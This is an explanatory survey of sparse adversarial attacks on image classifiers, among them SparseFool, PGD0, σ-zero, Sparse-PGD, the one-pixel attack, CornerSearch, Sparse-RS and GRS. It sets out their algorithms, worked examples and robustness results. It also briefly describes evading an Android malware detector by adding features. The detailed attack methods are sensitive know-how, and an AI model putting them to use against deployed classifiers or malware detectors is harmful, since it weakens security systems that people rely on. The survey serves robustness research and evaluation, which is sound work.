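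The same paper shows how easily a failed gradient attack can be mistaken for evidence that a network is robust. Defensive distillation, a training method meant to block adversarial examples, had almost always defeated JSMA. Carlini and Wagner found that distillation made the raw scores about 100 times larger. This pushed the softmax outputs so close to 0 or 1 that their gradients rounded to zero in ordinary computer arithmetic, and a version of JSMA that relied on those gradients could not use them to choose pixels. Their own L0 attack uses the raw scores and succeeded on every image, changing an average of 19 pixels on the distilled MNIST network, compared with 16 on the undistilled one.

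### Replacing the count with the L1 size

Another option is to minimise the L1 size of the change instead of the number of inputs changed, since the L1 size is convex and has a slope almost everywhere. For a linear model, this tends to give a sparse change. Lowering the margin by $M$ through input $i$ alone takes a change of $M/|w_i|$, so the total is smallest when the whole change is on the input with the largest weight.

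But the required change may be larger than the input's range allows. In case A of the linear example in the previous section, the margin was 0.9 and the largest weights were 0.5, so the L1 solution moves one input by 1.8. If that input can move by only 0.5, the margin falls by only 0.25 and the attack fails.

Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2018), in *SparseFool*, saw the same failure on a real network. They started with DeepFool, a dense attack that repeatedly treats the network as linear and steps to the nearest boundary, and adapted it to minimise the L1 size of the change. The adapted attack fooled VGG-16, an ImageNet network, on almost every image by changing 0.037% of the pixels on average. Many of those pixels had impossible values, but clipping them to the valid range cut the success rate to 13%. Clipping during the search didn't help either.

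SparseFool deals with the limits one input at a time. It runs the ordinary L2 version of DeepFool to find a point $x_B$ on the nearby decision boundary. The gradient there gives a vector $w$ at right angles to the boundary, and the attack treats the boundary as the flat surface through $x_B$ perpendicular to $w$. It then picks the input $d$ with the largest weight and moves it by

$$r_d = \frac{|w^\top (x - x_B)|}{|w_d|} \cdot \text{sign}(w_d)$$

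which would be exactly enough to reach the surface if the input had unlimited range. If the input hits its limit first, SparseFool leaves it there and moves on to the one with the next largest weight. In case A, this means moving three inputs by the full 0.5 and a fourth by 0.3, which brings the margin to zero.

Real boundaries are only flat locally, so the network may still give the correct label when the image reaches the estimated boundary. If it does, SparseFool runs DeepFool again from the new image and repeats the process. Aiming slightly past the boundary reduces the number of repeats but changes more pixels.

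SparseFool fooled four ImageNet networks on every image. It changed a median of 0.14% to 0.29% of the pixels, depending on the network, and took between 5 and 10 seconds per image. When Modas and colleagues instead picked the same number of colour values at random and set them to random extremes, they fooled the same networks on only 9.6% to 18.2% of images, so most of the effect came from choosing the right places and values. They also tested limits on how far each value could move, using 100 ImageNet images. The number of pixels needed hardly fell once the limit reached about 25 steps on the 256-level scale, which suggests that this attack gained little from larger changes.

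Modas and colleagues acknowledge that their attack often changes more pixels than necessary, because the L1 shortcut replaces the original problem with an easier one. The approximation is best when the image is already close to the decision boundary.

### Keeping the k largest changes

Croce and Hein adapted projected gradient descent to a pixel budget in 2019. Their attack, PGD0, needs the budget $k$ in advance. Each iteration takes a step that increases the network's error,

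$$u = x' + \eta \, \frac{\nabla L(x')}{\|\nabla L(x')\|_1}$$

where $x'$ is the current image, $L$ is the error and $\eta$ is the step size. The point $u$ usually differs from the original image $x$ at every pixel, so the attack must find the nearest valid image that differs at no more than $k$. This part has an exact solution. Clip every value of $u$ to the range from 0 to 1, call the result $v$, and compute for each pixel $i$

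$$\phi_i = \sum_{j=1}^{3} (u_{ij} - x_{ij})^2 - \sum_{j=1}^{3} (u_{ij} - v_{ij})^2$$

The $k$ pixels with the largest $\phi_i$ keep their clipped values, and all the others return to their original colours.

When nothing needs clipping, the second sum is zero and the rule keeps the $k$ largest changes. Clipping can change this order. For example, one pixel in a greyscale image might go from 0.9 to 1.3 and another from 0.2 to 0.5. The first change is larger, but the pixel can only reach 1, so its $\phi$ is $0.4^2 - 0.3^2 = 0.07$. The second pixel's $\phi$ is $0.3^2 = 0.09$, so the rule keeps the second pixel if the budget is one.

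Zhong and colleagues found that the search can still get stuck even though the projection is exact. The chosen pixels carry their changes into the next iteration, while every other pixel starts again from its original colour. To replace a chosen pixel, a new one has to gain more in one step than the chosen pixel has built up over several. Croce and Hein reduced the problem with ten random restarts. When allowed to change up to ten pixels per image, PGD0 cut the accuracy of an ordinary CIFAR-10 network from about 88% to 7.0%. It did less well on larger images, with a success rate of 39.3% when allowed to change up to 100 pixels on a version of ImageNet with the classes merged into nine groups.

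### σ-zero and its smooth stand-in for the count

Two attacks from 2024 keep the ease of gradient descent without giving up control of the support. Cinà and colleagues built σ-zero, which they presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, to find the smallest support it can. It replaces the L0 count with

$$\hat{\ell}_0(\delta) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \frac{\delta_i^2}{\delta_i^2 + \sigma}, \qquad \sigma = 0.001$$

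An unchanged value adds 0 to this sum, a change of 0.01 adds 0.09, a change of 0.1 adds 0.91, and a change of 0.5 adds 0.996. The sum is therefore close to the true count when the changes are large, but it rises smoothly, so gradient descent can minimise it. The slope is steepest for small changes, and is about 26 times as steep at 0.3 as at 0.9. Minimising the sum therefore pushes small changes towards zero much more strongly than large ones.

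The attack minimises this stand-in together with a measure of whether the network is still right:

$$\max\big(m(x+\delta),\, 0\big) + \mathbb{1}[f(x+\delta) = y] + \frac{1}{d}\, \hat{\ell}_0(\delta)$$

Here $m$ is the margin, $f$ gives the network's label and $y$ is the correct label. The middle term has no gradient and adds 1 as long as the network's label is correct. Dividing the last term by the number of input values $d$ keeps it below 1, so no reduction in the count can make up for losing a successful attack. Once the network is wrong, the first two terms are zero and the search only has to reduce the count. The search therefore alternates between fooling the network and reducing the count, without a constant like Carlini and Wagner's $c$ that has to be tuned for each image.

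Starting from a perturbation of zero, each iteration runs as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of the whole expression and divide it by its largest entry, ignoring signs, so that the steepest entry becomes 1 or −1.
2. Move $\delta$ against this gradient by the step size, which starts at 1, and clip the result so that the image stays valid.
3. Set every entry of $\delta$ smaller than a threshold $\tau$ to exactly zero. The threshold starts at 0.3.
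4. Reduce the step size according to a fixed schedule.
5. If the network is now wrong, raise $\tau$ by 0.01 times the step size. If it is still right, lower $\tau$ by the same amount.
6. If the network is wrong and the support is smaller than any found so far, save the perturbation.

With these settings, only values whose slope is at least 30% of the steepest can remain changed after the first iteration. The threshold then adjusts for each image, rising while the attack is succeeding, which removes more of the weaker changes, and falling when the attack has removed too many. This thresholding step is needed to set changes to exactly zero. When Cinà and colleagues removed it, the smooth count that guides the search left small changes at all the inputs.

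The attack ran for 1,000 iterations with the same settings on 18 networks. It changed a median of 11 colour values on a CIFAR-10 network trained to resist L-infinity attacks, 32 on one trained to resist L1 attacks, and 5 on an ordinary ImageNet network. These medians include images the networks already got wrong, which lowers them somewhat.

σ-zero succeeded on every image in the main tests when there was no limit on how many inputs it could change. Under fixed limits, it had the highest success rate in 17 of 18 comparisons, and a version of Sparse-PGD had the highest in the other.

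### Sparse-PGD and its separate mask

Zhong and colleagues designed Sparse-PGD for a fixed pixel budget. It splits the perturbation into values and locations:

$$\delta = p \odot m$$

The array $p$ holds a proposed change for every colour value in the image. The mask $m$ holds a 0 or 1 for each pixel, with at most $k$ ones. The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry, so a pixel's proposed change takes effect only if its mask entry is 1. Since one mask entry covers all three colours, $k$ limits the number of pixels changed. An earlier attack called SAIF also separated the proposed changes from the mask, but Zhong and colleagues report that it tends to get stuck and does poorly against adversarially trained networks.

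Choosing the new values is easier than choosing which inputs to change, because the values only have to keep the image valid. Sparse-PGD moves each value by a fixed step in the direction that increases the network's error, then clips the result, as a dense L-infinity attack would.

The mask is harder, since a 0 cannot move gradually to 1. Sparse-PGD therefore keeps a second array, $\tilde{m}$, with a number for each pixel that can change by any amount. At each iteration, it applies the sigmoid function $s$, which maps these numbers to values between 0 and 1, then sets the $k$ largest to 1 and the rest to 0. Suppose four pixels have the numbers 1.2, 0.9, 0.8 and −0.5, and the budget is two. The mask selects the first two pixels. Raising the third number to 0.95 would switch the mask to the first and third pixels, but raising it only to 0.85 would not change the image.

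This top-$k$ step has no useful slope, so Sparse-PGD leaves it out when computing the gradient for $\tilde{m}$ and uses the approximation

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \tilde{m}} \approx \frac{\partial L}{\partial \delta} \odot p \odot s'(\tilde{m})$$

with the three colours of each pixel added together. The first two factors are a gradient multiplied by a change, the same product that Carlini and Wagner used to decide which pixel to drop. Here it also applies to pixels outside the mask, where it estimates how much the error would grow if the attack switched on the change stored there. The estimate relies on slopes at the current image, which can mislead for so large a jump (the next section covers a bound on when to trust them).

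Updating the stored values raises a similar question. The true gradient with respect to $p$ is zero wherever the mask is zero:

$$g_p = \frac{\partial L}{\partial \delta} \odot m \qquad\qquad \tilde{g}_p = \frac{\partial L}{\partial \delta} \odot s(\tilde{m})$$

The projected gradient $g_p$ changes only the $k$ selected pixels, so a pixel that enters the mask later may have a random or outdated colour. The unprojected gradient $\tilde{g}_p$ replaces the mask with the sigmoid values, which are never exactly zero, so every pixel gets an update. Because the attack uses only the sign of each gradient entry, a pixel with a low sigmoid value changes as much as one with a high value. Its colour stays current, which allows a fairer test of the pixel as a replacement.

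Neither version is always better, so Zhong and colleagues run the attack once with each. They describe the projected gradient as better at improving the current set of pixels and the unprojected one as better at exploring other sets. To avoid getting stuck, the attack fills $\tilde{m}$ with new random numbers if the mask stays the same for three iterations in a row and the network still classifies the image correctly. Sparse-PGD does well with few iterations, which makes it fast enough for adversarial training.

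### Counting groups of pixels

The attacks so far don't care whether the chosen pixels are next to each other. Heshmati, Soleimani Roudi and colleagues (2025), in *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks*, introduced ATOS, which can count single colour values, whole pixels or square blocks of the image. Its smooth count adds up one term for each group $G$:

$$\sum_{G} \left(1 - \exp\left(-\frac{\sum_{i \in G} \delta_i^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)\right)$$

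A term is 0 if nothing in the group has changed. For a small $\sigma$, it is close to 1 if anything in the group has changed noticeably. If each group consists of one pixel's three colour values, the sum approximates the number of changed pixels.

ATOS uses overlapping groups to get connected patches. On CIFAR-10, these are 4×4 windows that slide across the image one pixel at a time, so each pixel that isn't near the edge belongs to 16 windows. Changing two distant pixels affects 32 windows, but changing two neighbours in the same row affects only 20 because they share 12. The penalty is therefore smaller for changes that lie close together. On ImageNet, the windows are 16×16 and move two pixels at a time.

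The parameter $\sigma$ starts out large, which makes the smooth count convex over the range of perturbations the attack considers. In the basic version, ATOS halves $\sigma$ after every 200 iterations, so the smooth count gradually approaches a true count. Heshmati and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the search converges to a stationary point, where the slope is zero, but this point may not have the smallest support. At the end, ATOS rounds the image to the 256 levels of an ordinary image file, which turns the tiniest changes into exact zeros. If the rounded image no longer fools the network, the attack gives more weight to misclassification and starts again.

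An optional term limits the largest single change. The researchers report a 100% success rate on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with sparser and more connected perturbations than those of earlier methods. They also propose using the patches to show which parts of an image a network relies on. Scattered pixels are less suitable for this.

### How the optimiser affects sparsity

When an attack limits the L1 size instead of the count, the support depends partly on how the attack searches. In *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026) compared two attacks with almost the same limit. L1-APGD is a form of projected gradient descent for the L1 size. AFW uses the Frank-Wolfe method, which replaces the projection step with a simpler linear problem over the allowed set at each iteration. AFW works only for norms with $p$ above 1, so they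 ran it at $p = 1.01$.

They tested nine networks on four sets of images and adjusted each attack's budget until accuracy fell to a third of its normal level, so that the attacks were about equally effective. For most networks, L1-APGD changed more pixels than AFW, with or without adversarial training. The small difference in $p$ probably didn't cause this, because a norm with $p$ slightly above 1 should, if anything, favour sparsity a little less. When an attack under an L1 limit changes many pixels, this may therefore be due as much to the optimiser as to the network.

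Duhme and colleagues also varied $p$ from 1 to 2 and measured how unevenly each perturbation spread its changes. Sparsity peaked near $p = 1.3$, whereas the usual reasoning about L1 would suggest a steady rise towards $p = 1$. They attributed this mainly to differences in how the two algorithms, AFW and L1-APGD, behave. However, they used AFW for every value above 1, so the switch to L1-APGD at exactly 1 cannot by itself explain a peak at 1.3.

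## Choosing which inputs to change by trial and error

A gradient only predicts what a pixel change will do. An attacker can also make the change, run the network on the altered image and read the new scores. Researchers call each run a query. Queries suit black-box attacks, and they measure the effect of a large change directly. Sharif and colleagues also used them to search for eyeglass colours, as a later section explains. But a query tests only one candidate, while a gradient gives a prediction for every pixel at once, so the choice of which candidate to try next matters a great deal.

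### The one-pixel attack

*One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2017) limits the attack to a single pixel. Each candidate attack consists of five numbers: the pixel's two coordinates and its new red, green and blue values. A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels, and each can take about 16.8 million colours, so there are roughly 17 billion candidates.

To search them, Su and colleagues used differential evolution, which improves a population of candidates without gradients:

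1. Start with 400 candidates at random positions and with random colours.
2. Produce a "child" for each candidate. Pick three members of the population at random and add half the difference between the second and the third to the first.
3. Query the network with each child. The child replaces its own parent if it does better, for example by giving the target class a higher probability.
4. Repeat for up to 100 generations. The targeted attacks on CIFAR-10 stopped early once the target's probability passed 50%.

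Suppose the three members are (10, 12, 200, 30, 90), (20, 8, 100, 250, 40) and (14, 16, 60, 150, 40). Half the difference between the last two is (3, −4, 20, 50, 0), so the child changes the pixel at (13, 8) to the colour (220, 80, 90). The moves are large while the candidates are scattered and shrink as they gather around promising pixels. Because a child competes only with its own parent, one strong candidate cannot quickly crowd out the rest. (The paper prints a plus sign where the standard formula takes a difference, but describes the formula as the usual one.)

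The tests used three CIFAR-10 networks that were common at the time. This table gives the share of 500 images on which a single pixel was enough to produce some wrong label:

| Network | Kaggle images, differential evolution | Kaggle images, random pixel changes | Original CIFAR-10 images, differential evolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Convolutional Network | 68.71% | 49.70% | 22.60% |
| Network in Network | 72.85% | 41.72% | 35.20% |
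| VGG16 | 63.53% | 15.57% | 31.40% |

The high figures come from a version of the test set on the competition site Kaggle, where some images are blurred, rotated or speckled with bad pixels. That test also included images the networks already got wrong. On the original test set, Su and colleagues attacked only correctly classified images, and the success rate fell to between 23% and 35%. The networks misclassified only about 12% to 15% of the Kaggle images, so those errors explain just part of the gap. Su and colleagues suggest that the networks were more accurate and more confident on the cleaner images. *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* (2019) used the same search settings and also excluded images the network had already misclassified.

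Random changes worked surprisingly well on two of the networks, so pixels that could flip the label must have been common in those networks. The benefit of differential evolution is harder to judge because the paper describes the random search as 100 attempts per image in one place and as 80,000 evaluations in another.

Changing three pixels instead of one raised the success rate on the All Convolutional Network from 68.71% to 86.53% of the Kaggle images. Some wrong labels were more common than others, with cats often mislabeled as dogs but hardly ever as cars. On ImageNet, changing one pixel fooled AlexNet on about 16% of 150 images resized to 227×227. AlexNet dates from 2012 and classified only 57% of the unaltered images correctly, so these rates are weak evidence about current networks.

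The search also took between 12,400 and 20,000 evaluations on average to produce an adversarial CIFAR-10 image, depending on the network. An attacker who settles for the eight extreme colours can try every possible one-pixel change to a CIFAR-10 image in only 8,192 evaluations.

### CornerSearch

Croce and Hein's 2019 attack, CornerSearch, uses this idea. It makes eight copies of the image for every pixel, with that pixel set to a different extreme colour in each copy. If one of the copies fools the network, the attack stops. Otherwise, it measures how far each of these one-pixel changes moves the network's scores towards each wrong class.

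For each wrong class, the attack sorts the changes by that class's score minus the correct class's score. It makes one more list for the untargeted case, sorted by effect on the margin. It then combines changes from the top $N$ places of a list, drawing the change in place $i$ with probability

$$P(i) = \frac{2N - 2i + 1}{N^2}$$

With $N = 100$, the setting for CIFAR-10, the best change has a 1.99% chance of being picked on each draw, and the hundredth-best has a 0.01% chance. Three quarters of the draws come from the top 50. CornerSearch tests 1,000 pairs from each list, then 1,000 combinations of three, and so on up to 50 pixels, stopping if a combination changes the classifier's decision.

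Croce and Hein considered adding the best remaining pixel one at a time, but this would need a new round of queries after every addition, and a poor early choice would weaken every later step. They instead test combinations that don't depend on one another, so a computer can test them in large batches and the search cannot get stuck. However, the lists are based on the original image, so a pixel that helps only after another pixel has changed will probably rank low and may never be tried.

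CornerSearch fooled a Network in Network classifier for CIFAR-10 on 99.56% of the correctly classified images, changing a median of two pixels. The median was 11 for Carlini and Wagner's attack, 12 for SparseFool and 47 for JSMA, although all three use gradients. On the version of ImageNet with nine merged classes, CornerSearch changed a median of 50 pixels and SparseFool 101. But CornerSearch succeeded on 93% of those images, compared with 100% for SparseFool, and took about 55 times as long.

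Croce and Hein also tried to make the changes hard to see, using a variant that can only brighten or darken a pixel, by an amount that depends on how much the colours vary around it. Pixels in flat areas or along exactly horizontal or vertical edges don't change. This made the attack much weaker, evidently because much of a sparse attack's power comes from the size of each change. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network kept 52.4% robust accuracy when the variant could change 100 pixels, compared with 2.2% when the original attack could change only ten.

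### Sparse-RS

For a 224×224 image, CornerSearch needs 401,408 queries before it tests its first combination. Sparse-RS, by Croce and colleagues, skips the ranking and improves a whole set of pixels by random search. The version for scattered pixels works as follows (other versions handle patches and frames):

1. Choose $k$ pixels at random and give each a random extreme colour.
2. Pick some of these pixels at random and restore their original colours. Change the same number of other pixels, also chosen at random, to random extreme colours.
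3. Query the network. Keep the swap if the loss has fallen, and undo it otherwise.
4. Repeat until the network gives a wrong label or the queries run out.

The attack is designed to lower a loss, which is the margin for an untargeted attack and the cross-entropy for a targeted one. The cross-entropy falls as the target class becomes more probable. Every candidate is built to stay within the pixel budget, so the attack needs no projection step.

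The attack swaps fewer pixels as the search goes on. On ImageNet, with a budget of 50 pixels and a limit of 10,000 queries, an untargeted attack starts by swapping seven or eight. It swaps four from step 50, three from step 200, two from step 1,000 and one from step 4,000. Swapping many pixels speeds up exploration while the current set is poor, but late in the search it would probably throw out useful pixels along with useless ones. When Croce and colleagues kept the number constant, attacks with small swaps still succeeded often but used more queries, while those with the largest swaps succeeded clearly less often.

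This table gives the results for untargeted attacks on two ordinary ImageNet networks, with failed attempts included in the query counts:

| Network | Pixel budget | Success rate | Mean queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 50 | 97.6% | 737 | 88 |
| VGG-16 | 150 | 100% | 171 | 25 |
| ResNet-50 | 50 | 94.6% | 1,176 | 150 |
| ResNet-50 | 150 | 100% | 359 | 49 |

Targeted attacks need more queries. With 150 pixels and a random target class, Sparse-RS succeeded on 98.2% of images for VGG-16, using an average of 9,895 queries, and on 95.6% for ResNet-50, using an average of 14,470.

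An attacker without access to gradients can also estimate them by comparing the model's scores for slightly different images. Croce and colleagues adapted PGD0 to do this, and with 50 pixels it succeeded on only 49.1% of images for VGG-16 and 38.0% for ResNet-50. Even when PGD0 used true gradients, VGG-16 misclassified 87.0% of all test images, compared with 98.2% under Sparse-RS.

Random search can be useful even to someone with full access to a model. Two MNIST classifiers, ABS and Binary ABS, run an optimisation procedure for every prediction, which makes their gradients impractical to compute. Their developers had tested them with a black-box attack that could change 12 pixels, and they misclassified 31% and 23% of the digits. Sparse-RS raised these error rates to 55% and 51% on 100 test digits, so Croce and colleagues concluded that the classifiers were less robust than people had believed.

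The same search works on inputs other than images. Croce and colleagues attacked a detector of malicious Android apps that describes each app by 545,333 yes-or-no features. To keep the app working, the attack could only add features, and only in the part of the app that declares its components and permissions. The search only involves choosing which features to add, whereas for images it also involves choosing colours.

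#### Why random swaps need so few queries

Ranking the inputs of even a linear model exactly takes about 150,000 queries for an ImageNet image, because the attacker has to measure them one at a time. But an attack rarely needs the very best inputs. Croce and colleagues calculated how long random search takes to find $k$ inputs that are all among the best $m$, assuming that the model is linear, each input is either on or off, and each step swaps one input.

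With $k = 150$ and $m = 15,000$ (about the best tenth of the inputs), their formula gives an average of about 8,500 queries. Accepting somewhat worse inputs cuts the number of queries by a factor of almost 18. Neural networks are only approximately linear near an image, so this estimate illustrates the principle but doesn't predict how many queries a real attack would need.

### Other proposals, and attacks that see only the label

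Later attacks generate candidates differently. *Density Feedback Control for Transferability of Generative Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes one that rearranges a few of the image's own pixels and another that uses a Bayesian search to select replacement pixels from a synthetic image. Other attacks use reinforcement learning to search for vulnerable patches.

Sparse-RS cannot run on a network that returns only its label, because a swap that lowers the margin from 1.8 to 1.5 leaves the label unchanged. Sparse attacks for this setting can start from an image that already fools the network with many changed pixels, then reduce the number of changes. *RLGPA* (2026) describes two such attacks. The Pointwise attack restores original values and keeps each restoration only if the label stays wrong. SparseEvo evolves a population of masks that record which inputs remain changed.

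### Separating the proposal from the decision

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*, from November 2026, describes every pixel attack as a rule for proposing changes and a rule for accepting them. Sparse-RS proposes random changes and accepts only those that improve the attack. Sparse-PGD, the gradient attack with a separate mask, uses the gradient to propose changes and accepts all of them, even those that make the attack worse.

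Sparse-RS doesn't use the gradient, even where it would point to the right pixels, while Sparse-PGD has no safeguard for when the gradient points to the wrong ones. The paper proposes a new attack that uses the gradient to choose which changes to try, but keeps a change only if it lowers the margin. To design it, the researchers first asked how wrong a gradient can be about one pixel.

#### The error in predicting a full pixel change

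Let $g$ be the gradient of the margin at one pixel, with an entry for each colour, and let $v$ be the change in the pixel's colour. The first-order prediction is $\langle g, v \rangle$, which multiplies each entry by the change in that colour and adds up the results. The actual change in the margin, $\Delta m$, satisfies

$$|\Delta m - \langle g, v \rangle| \leq \frac{\lambda C}{2}$$

where $C$ is the number of colour channels, three for a colour image. The number $\lambda$ measures local curvature, or how fast the gradient at this pixel can change as the pixel's colour changes.

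The proof tracks the gradient as the pixel moves from its old colour to its new one. After a fraction $t$ of the move, the gradient may have changed by up to $\lambda t \|v\|$, where $\|v\|$ is the L2 size of the colour change. The resulting error adds up to at most $\lambda \|v\|^2/2$ over the whole path. No channel can change by more than 1, so $\|v\|^2$ is at most $C$.

If $\lambda$ is 0.2, for example, the prediction for a colour pixel can be off by up to 0.3. A predicted fall of 0.5 then guarantees a real fall of at least 0.2, but a predicted fall of 0.2 could be a rise of 0.1. If each channel changes by 0.01, the error is at most 0.00003. Gradients are therefore much more dependable for the small steps of dense attacks.

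The bound assumes that the gradient changes smoothly, which is only piecewise true in a ReLU network. The researchers did not estimate $\lambda$ for any real network, but they measured the gradient's reliability directly by comparing predicted and actual changes in the margin.

#### What happens when the gradient is useless

A simple example shows how much the acceptance rule matters. An image has 1,024 pixels, and the attack may change 20 of them. Fifty pixels are helpful, meaning that changing any one of them lowers the margin by the same amount, and the attack succeeds once it has changed ten of them. The gradient contains no information about which pixels are helpful.

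If the attack accepts every proposal, its current set of 20 pixels is never better than a random choice. The chance that such a set contains at least ten helpful pixels is no more than

$$\binom{20}{10} \left(\frac{50}{1024}\right)^{10} \approx 184{,}756 \times 7.7 \times 10^{-14} \approx 1.4 \times 10^{-8}$$

The first factor is the number of ways to pick 10 of the 20 pixels, and the second is an upper limit on the chance that all 10 are helpful. The attack succeeds about once in $7 \times 10^7$ steps.

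Now suppose that the attack swaps one pixel at a time and keeps only improvements. If it already has $j$ helpful pixels, a swap improves the set when it drops one of the $20 - j$ unhelpful pixels and adds one of the $50 - j$ helpful ones among the 1,004 pixels outside. The chance of this is

$$\frac{20 - j}{20} \times \frac{50 - j}{1004}$$

| Helpful pixels already in the set | Chance that a swap improves it | Average steps to gain one more |
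|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.98% | 20.1 |
| 3 | 3.98% | 25.1 |
| 6 | 3.07% | 32.6 |
| 9 | 2.25% | 44.5 |

If the search starts with no helpful pixels, the average steps for all ten gains add up to about 300. This search keeps every helpful pixel it finds, whereas the other has to find all ten at once.

The example assumes that the effects of different pixels add up, which is nearly true for the swaps that the researchers tested on real networks. They measured the effect of adding one pixel and of dropping another, and the sum of the two had a correlation of 0.95 or more with the effect of doing both together. The example also assumes that the gradient contains no information, which is an extreme case. On most networks, Sparse-PGD does far better than one success in $7 \times 10^7$ steps.

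#### Five rules for using the gradient

The researchers interrupted searches on 12 CIFAR-10 networks and five ImageNet networks and tested the gradient's predictions at those points. The results led to five rules:

1. Accept a change only if the margin actually falls. On nine CIFAR-10 networks with adversarial training, the correlation between the predicted and actual effect of changing a new pixel was only 0.10 to 0.28. On the ImageNet networks it ranged from −0.21 to 0.04.
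2. Follow the gradient's ranking of new pixels loosely. On two adversarially trained ImageNet networks, the top 0.1% of pixels should have lowered the margin by 0.07 to 0.08 on average, but changing them raised it by 0.02 to 0.05.
3. Follow the ranking of pixels to drop more closely. On the four adversarially trained ImageNet networks, the rank correlation between prediction and truth was 0.63 to 0.65 for dropping pixels, compared with 0.06 to 0.12 for adding them.
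4. Give a new pixel the extreme colour that the signs of the gradient suggest, and don't adjust it afterwards. This was the best of the eight extreme colours in 26% to 36% of cases on the nine CIFAR-10 networks and in 15% to 23% on ImageNet. A random guess would be right 12.5% of the time.
5. Do not propose the same pixel twice before the next accepted change. The gradient stays the same until then, so the search would otherwise keep returning to the same few favourites.

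A number $T$, called the temperature, sets how loosely or closely the attack follows its predictions. The attack converts each pixel's predicted benefit into a score $z$ with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then proposes pixels with probability proportional to $e^{z/T}$. A pixel two standard deviations above the mean is 7.4 times as likely to be proposed as an average pixel at $T = 1$, but only 1.6 times as likely at $T = 4$. As $T$ grows, the selection approaches the purely random choice in Sparse-RS.

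A high temperature also limits the damage from a misleading ranking. Let $\mu$ be the average score of the changes that would really help, and let $Z_T$ be the average of $e^{z/T}$ over all possible changes. The chance of proposing a helpful change is then at least

$$\exp\left(\frac{\mu}{T} - \log Z_T\right)$$

times what it would be with random proposals. Suppose that the scores follow a bell curve and the helpful changes lie half a standard deviation below the mean, so the ranking points the wrong way. At $T = 4$ the attack still keeps at least 86% of the random search's chance of finding an improvement, but at $T = 1$ the guarantee drops to 37%.

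#### How GRS works

The attack that follows these rules is called Gradient-guided Random Search, or GRS. With a budget of 20 pixels on a CIFAR-10 image, it starts from 20 random pixels with random colours and computes the margin and the gradient. It then scores each of the other 1,004 pixels by how much the gradient predicts the margin would fall if that pixel took its best extreme colour:

$$\Phi_i = \sum_c \max\big(-g_{ic}(1 - x_{ic}),\ g_{ic}\, x_{ic}\big)$$

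Here $x_{ic}$ is the current value of colour $c$ at pixel $i$, and $g_{ic}$ is the gradient there. For example, a pixel might have red, green and blue values of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5, with gradients of −0.3, 0.1 and 0.4. Raising red to 1 should lower the margin by 0.24, and reducing green and blue to 0 should lower it by 0.09 and 0.20. The pixel's score is the sum of these decreases, 0.53, and its proposed colour is pure red.

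GRS estimates how much each of the 20 already changed pixels contributes by multiplying its gradient by its change, as Carlini and Wagner did. It samples the pixels to drop at a temperature of 1, favoring those that seem to contribute least, and the pixels to add at a temperature of 4. The first swap replaces 16 of the 20 pixels, and this number halves at fixed points in the search until GRS swaps one pixel at a time.

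GRS then runs the network on the new image. If the margin has fallen, it keeps the swap, uses the new gradient and makes every pixel available again. If not, it returns to the previous image and draws a different swap, leaving out the pixels it just tried. If too few pixels are left, it makes them all available again. The search ends when the margin drops below zero.

Each GRS step needs a forward pass for the margin and a backward pass for the gradient. By the paper's count, this takes three times as much computation as a Sparse-RS query, so Sparse-RS can test three times as many swaps with the same computation. GRS also needs access to the model's gradients, so it cannot replace Sparse-RS in a black-box attack.

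#### Which parts of GRS matter

The researchers removed the rules from the attack to see what each contributed. Accepting every proposal weakened the attack by far the most. It raised robust accuracy, the share of images the attack failed to break, by 11.5 to 29.2 percentage points on five CIFAR-10 networks and by 9.1 to 24.0 points on five ImageNet networks. On an ordinary ResNet-50 with a budget of 50 pixels, for instance, robust accuracy rose from 3.3% to 27.3%.

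The other changes had smaller effects. When proposals could be repeated, the attack lost between 1.1 and 2.0 points on three adversarially trained ImageNet networks and 4.0 points on a CIFAR-10 network trained against Sparse-PGD, but no more than 0.4 points on the other networks. Further tests on the five CIFAR-10 networks used an earlier version of GRS that performed about equally well on that dataset. That version lost 0.9 to 2.5 points when it chose extreme colours at random, 0.5 to 1.3 when it chose pixels at random, and 1.3 to 5.9 when it didn't use the gradient at all. Checking each change therefore mattered more to this attack than using the gradient to propose changes.

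Sparse-PGD might not gain as much from the same check. Sparse-PGD and GRS without the check both accept every step, but on the four CIFAR-10 networks in this test that were not trained against Sparse-PGD, the better of its two versions failed to fool the network on only 5.8% to 10.0% of images. GRS without the check failed on 17.5% to 26.1%. GRS draws its pixels loosely, so without the check it probably moves away from good sets of pixels that Sparse-PGD would keep.

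It is unclear why the gradient helped GRS on the network trained against Sparse-PGD with the highest robust accuracy. The gradient's rankings were slightly worse than chance there, and its suggested colours were no better than chance. Yet GRS broke 3.4 percentage points more of the images than Sparse-RS did, and it was weaker without the gradient's guidance. The measurements cover one change at a time, so they could miss a benefit that builds up over many steps.

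## How few pixels it takes to fool current image classifiers

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*, the paper that introduced GRS, also measured how well 17 image classifiers withstand changes to a few pixels. Twelve classify CIFAR-10 images: one ordinary network, nine that other researchers had trained to resist dense attacks, and two that Zhong and colleagues had trained to resist sparse ones. The other five, an ordinary ResNet-50 and four networks adversarially trained against L-infinity attacks, classify ImageNet photographs. The networks trained against dense attacks all come from RobustBench, a public collection of robust models. The newest networks date from 2024, so the results are only indirect evidence about the largest vision systems in use today.

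The researchers attacked 2,000 CIFAR-10 test images (1,000 for the larger networks) and 1,000 ImageNet images, and tuned GRS on separate images. Each attack had 10,000 steps per image. After every apparent success, they ran the network again to confirm that its label was wrong, and checked that no more than $k$ pixels differed and that every colour value was valid. With 1,000 images, the sampling error is about ±1 percentage point for a robust accuracy of 3% and nearly ±3 points for 26%.

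### Sparse-AutoAttack

When an attack fails on an image, a better one might still succeed, so researchers usually combine several. The standard combination for pixel budgets is sparse-AutoAttack, which Zhong and Liu describe in *Sparse-PGD* (2024). It is modeled on AutoAttack, a set of four attacks for testing robustness to dense perturbations. Sparse-AutoAttack runs both versions of Sparse-PGD and then the black-box attack Sparse-RS, each for 10,000 iterations. An image counts as robust only if all three fail. To save time, the later attacks run only on images the earlier ones did not break.

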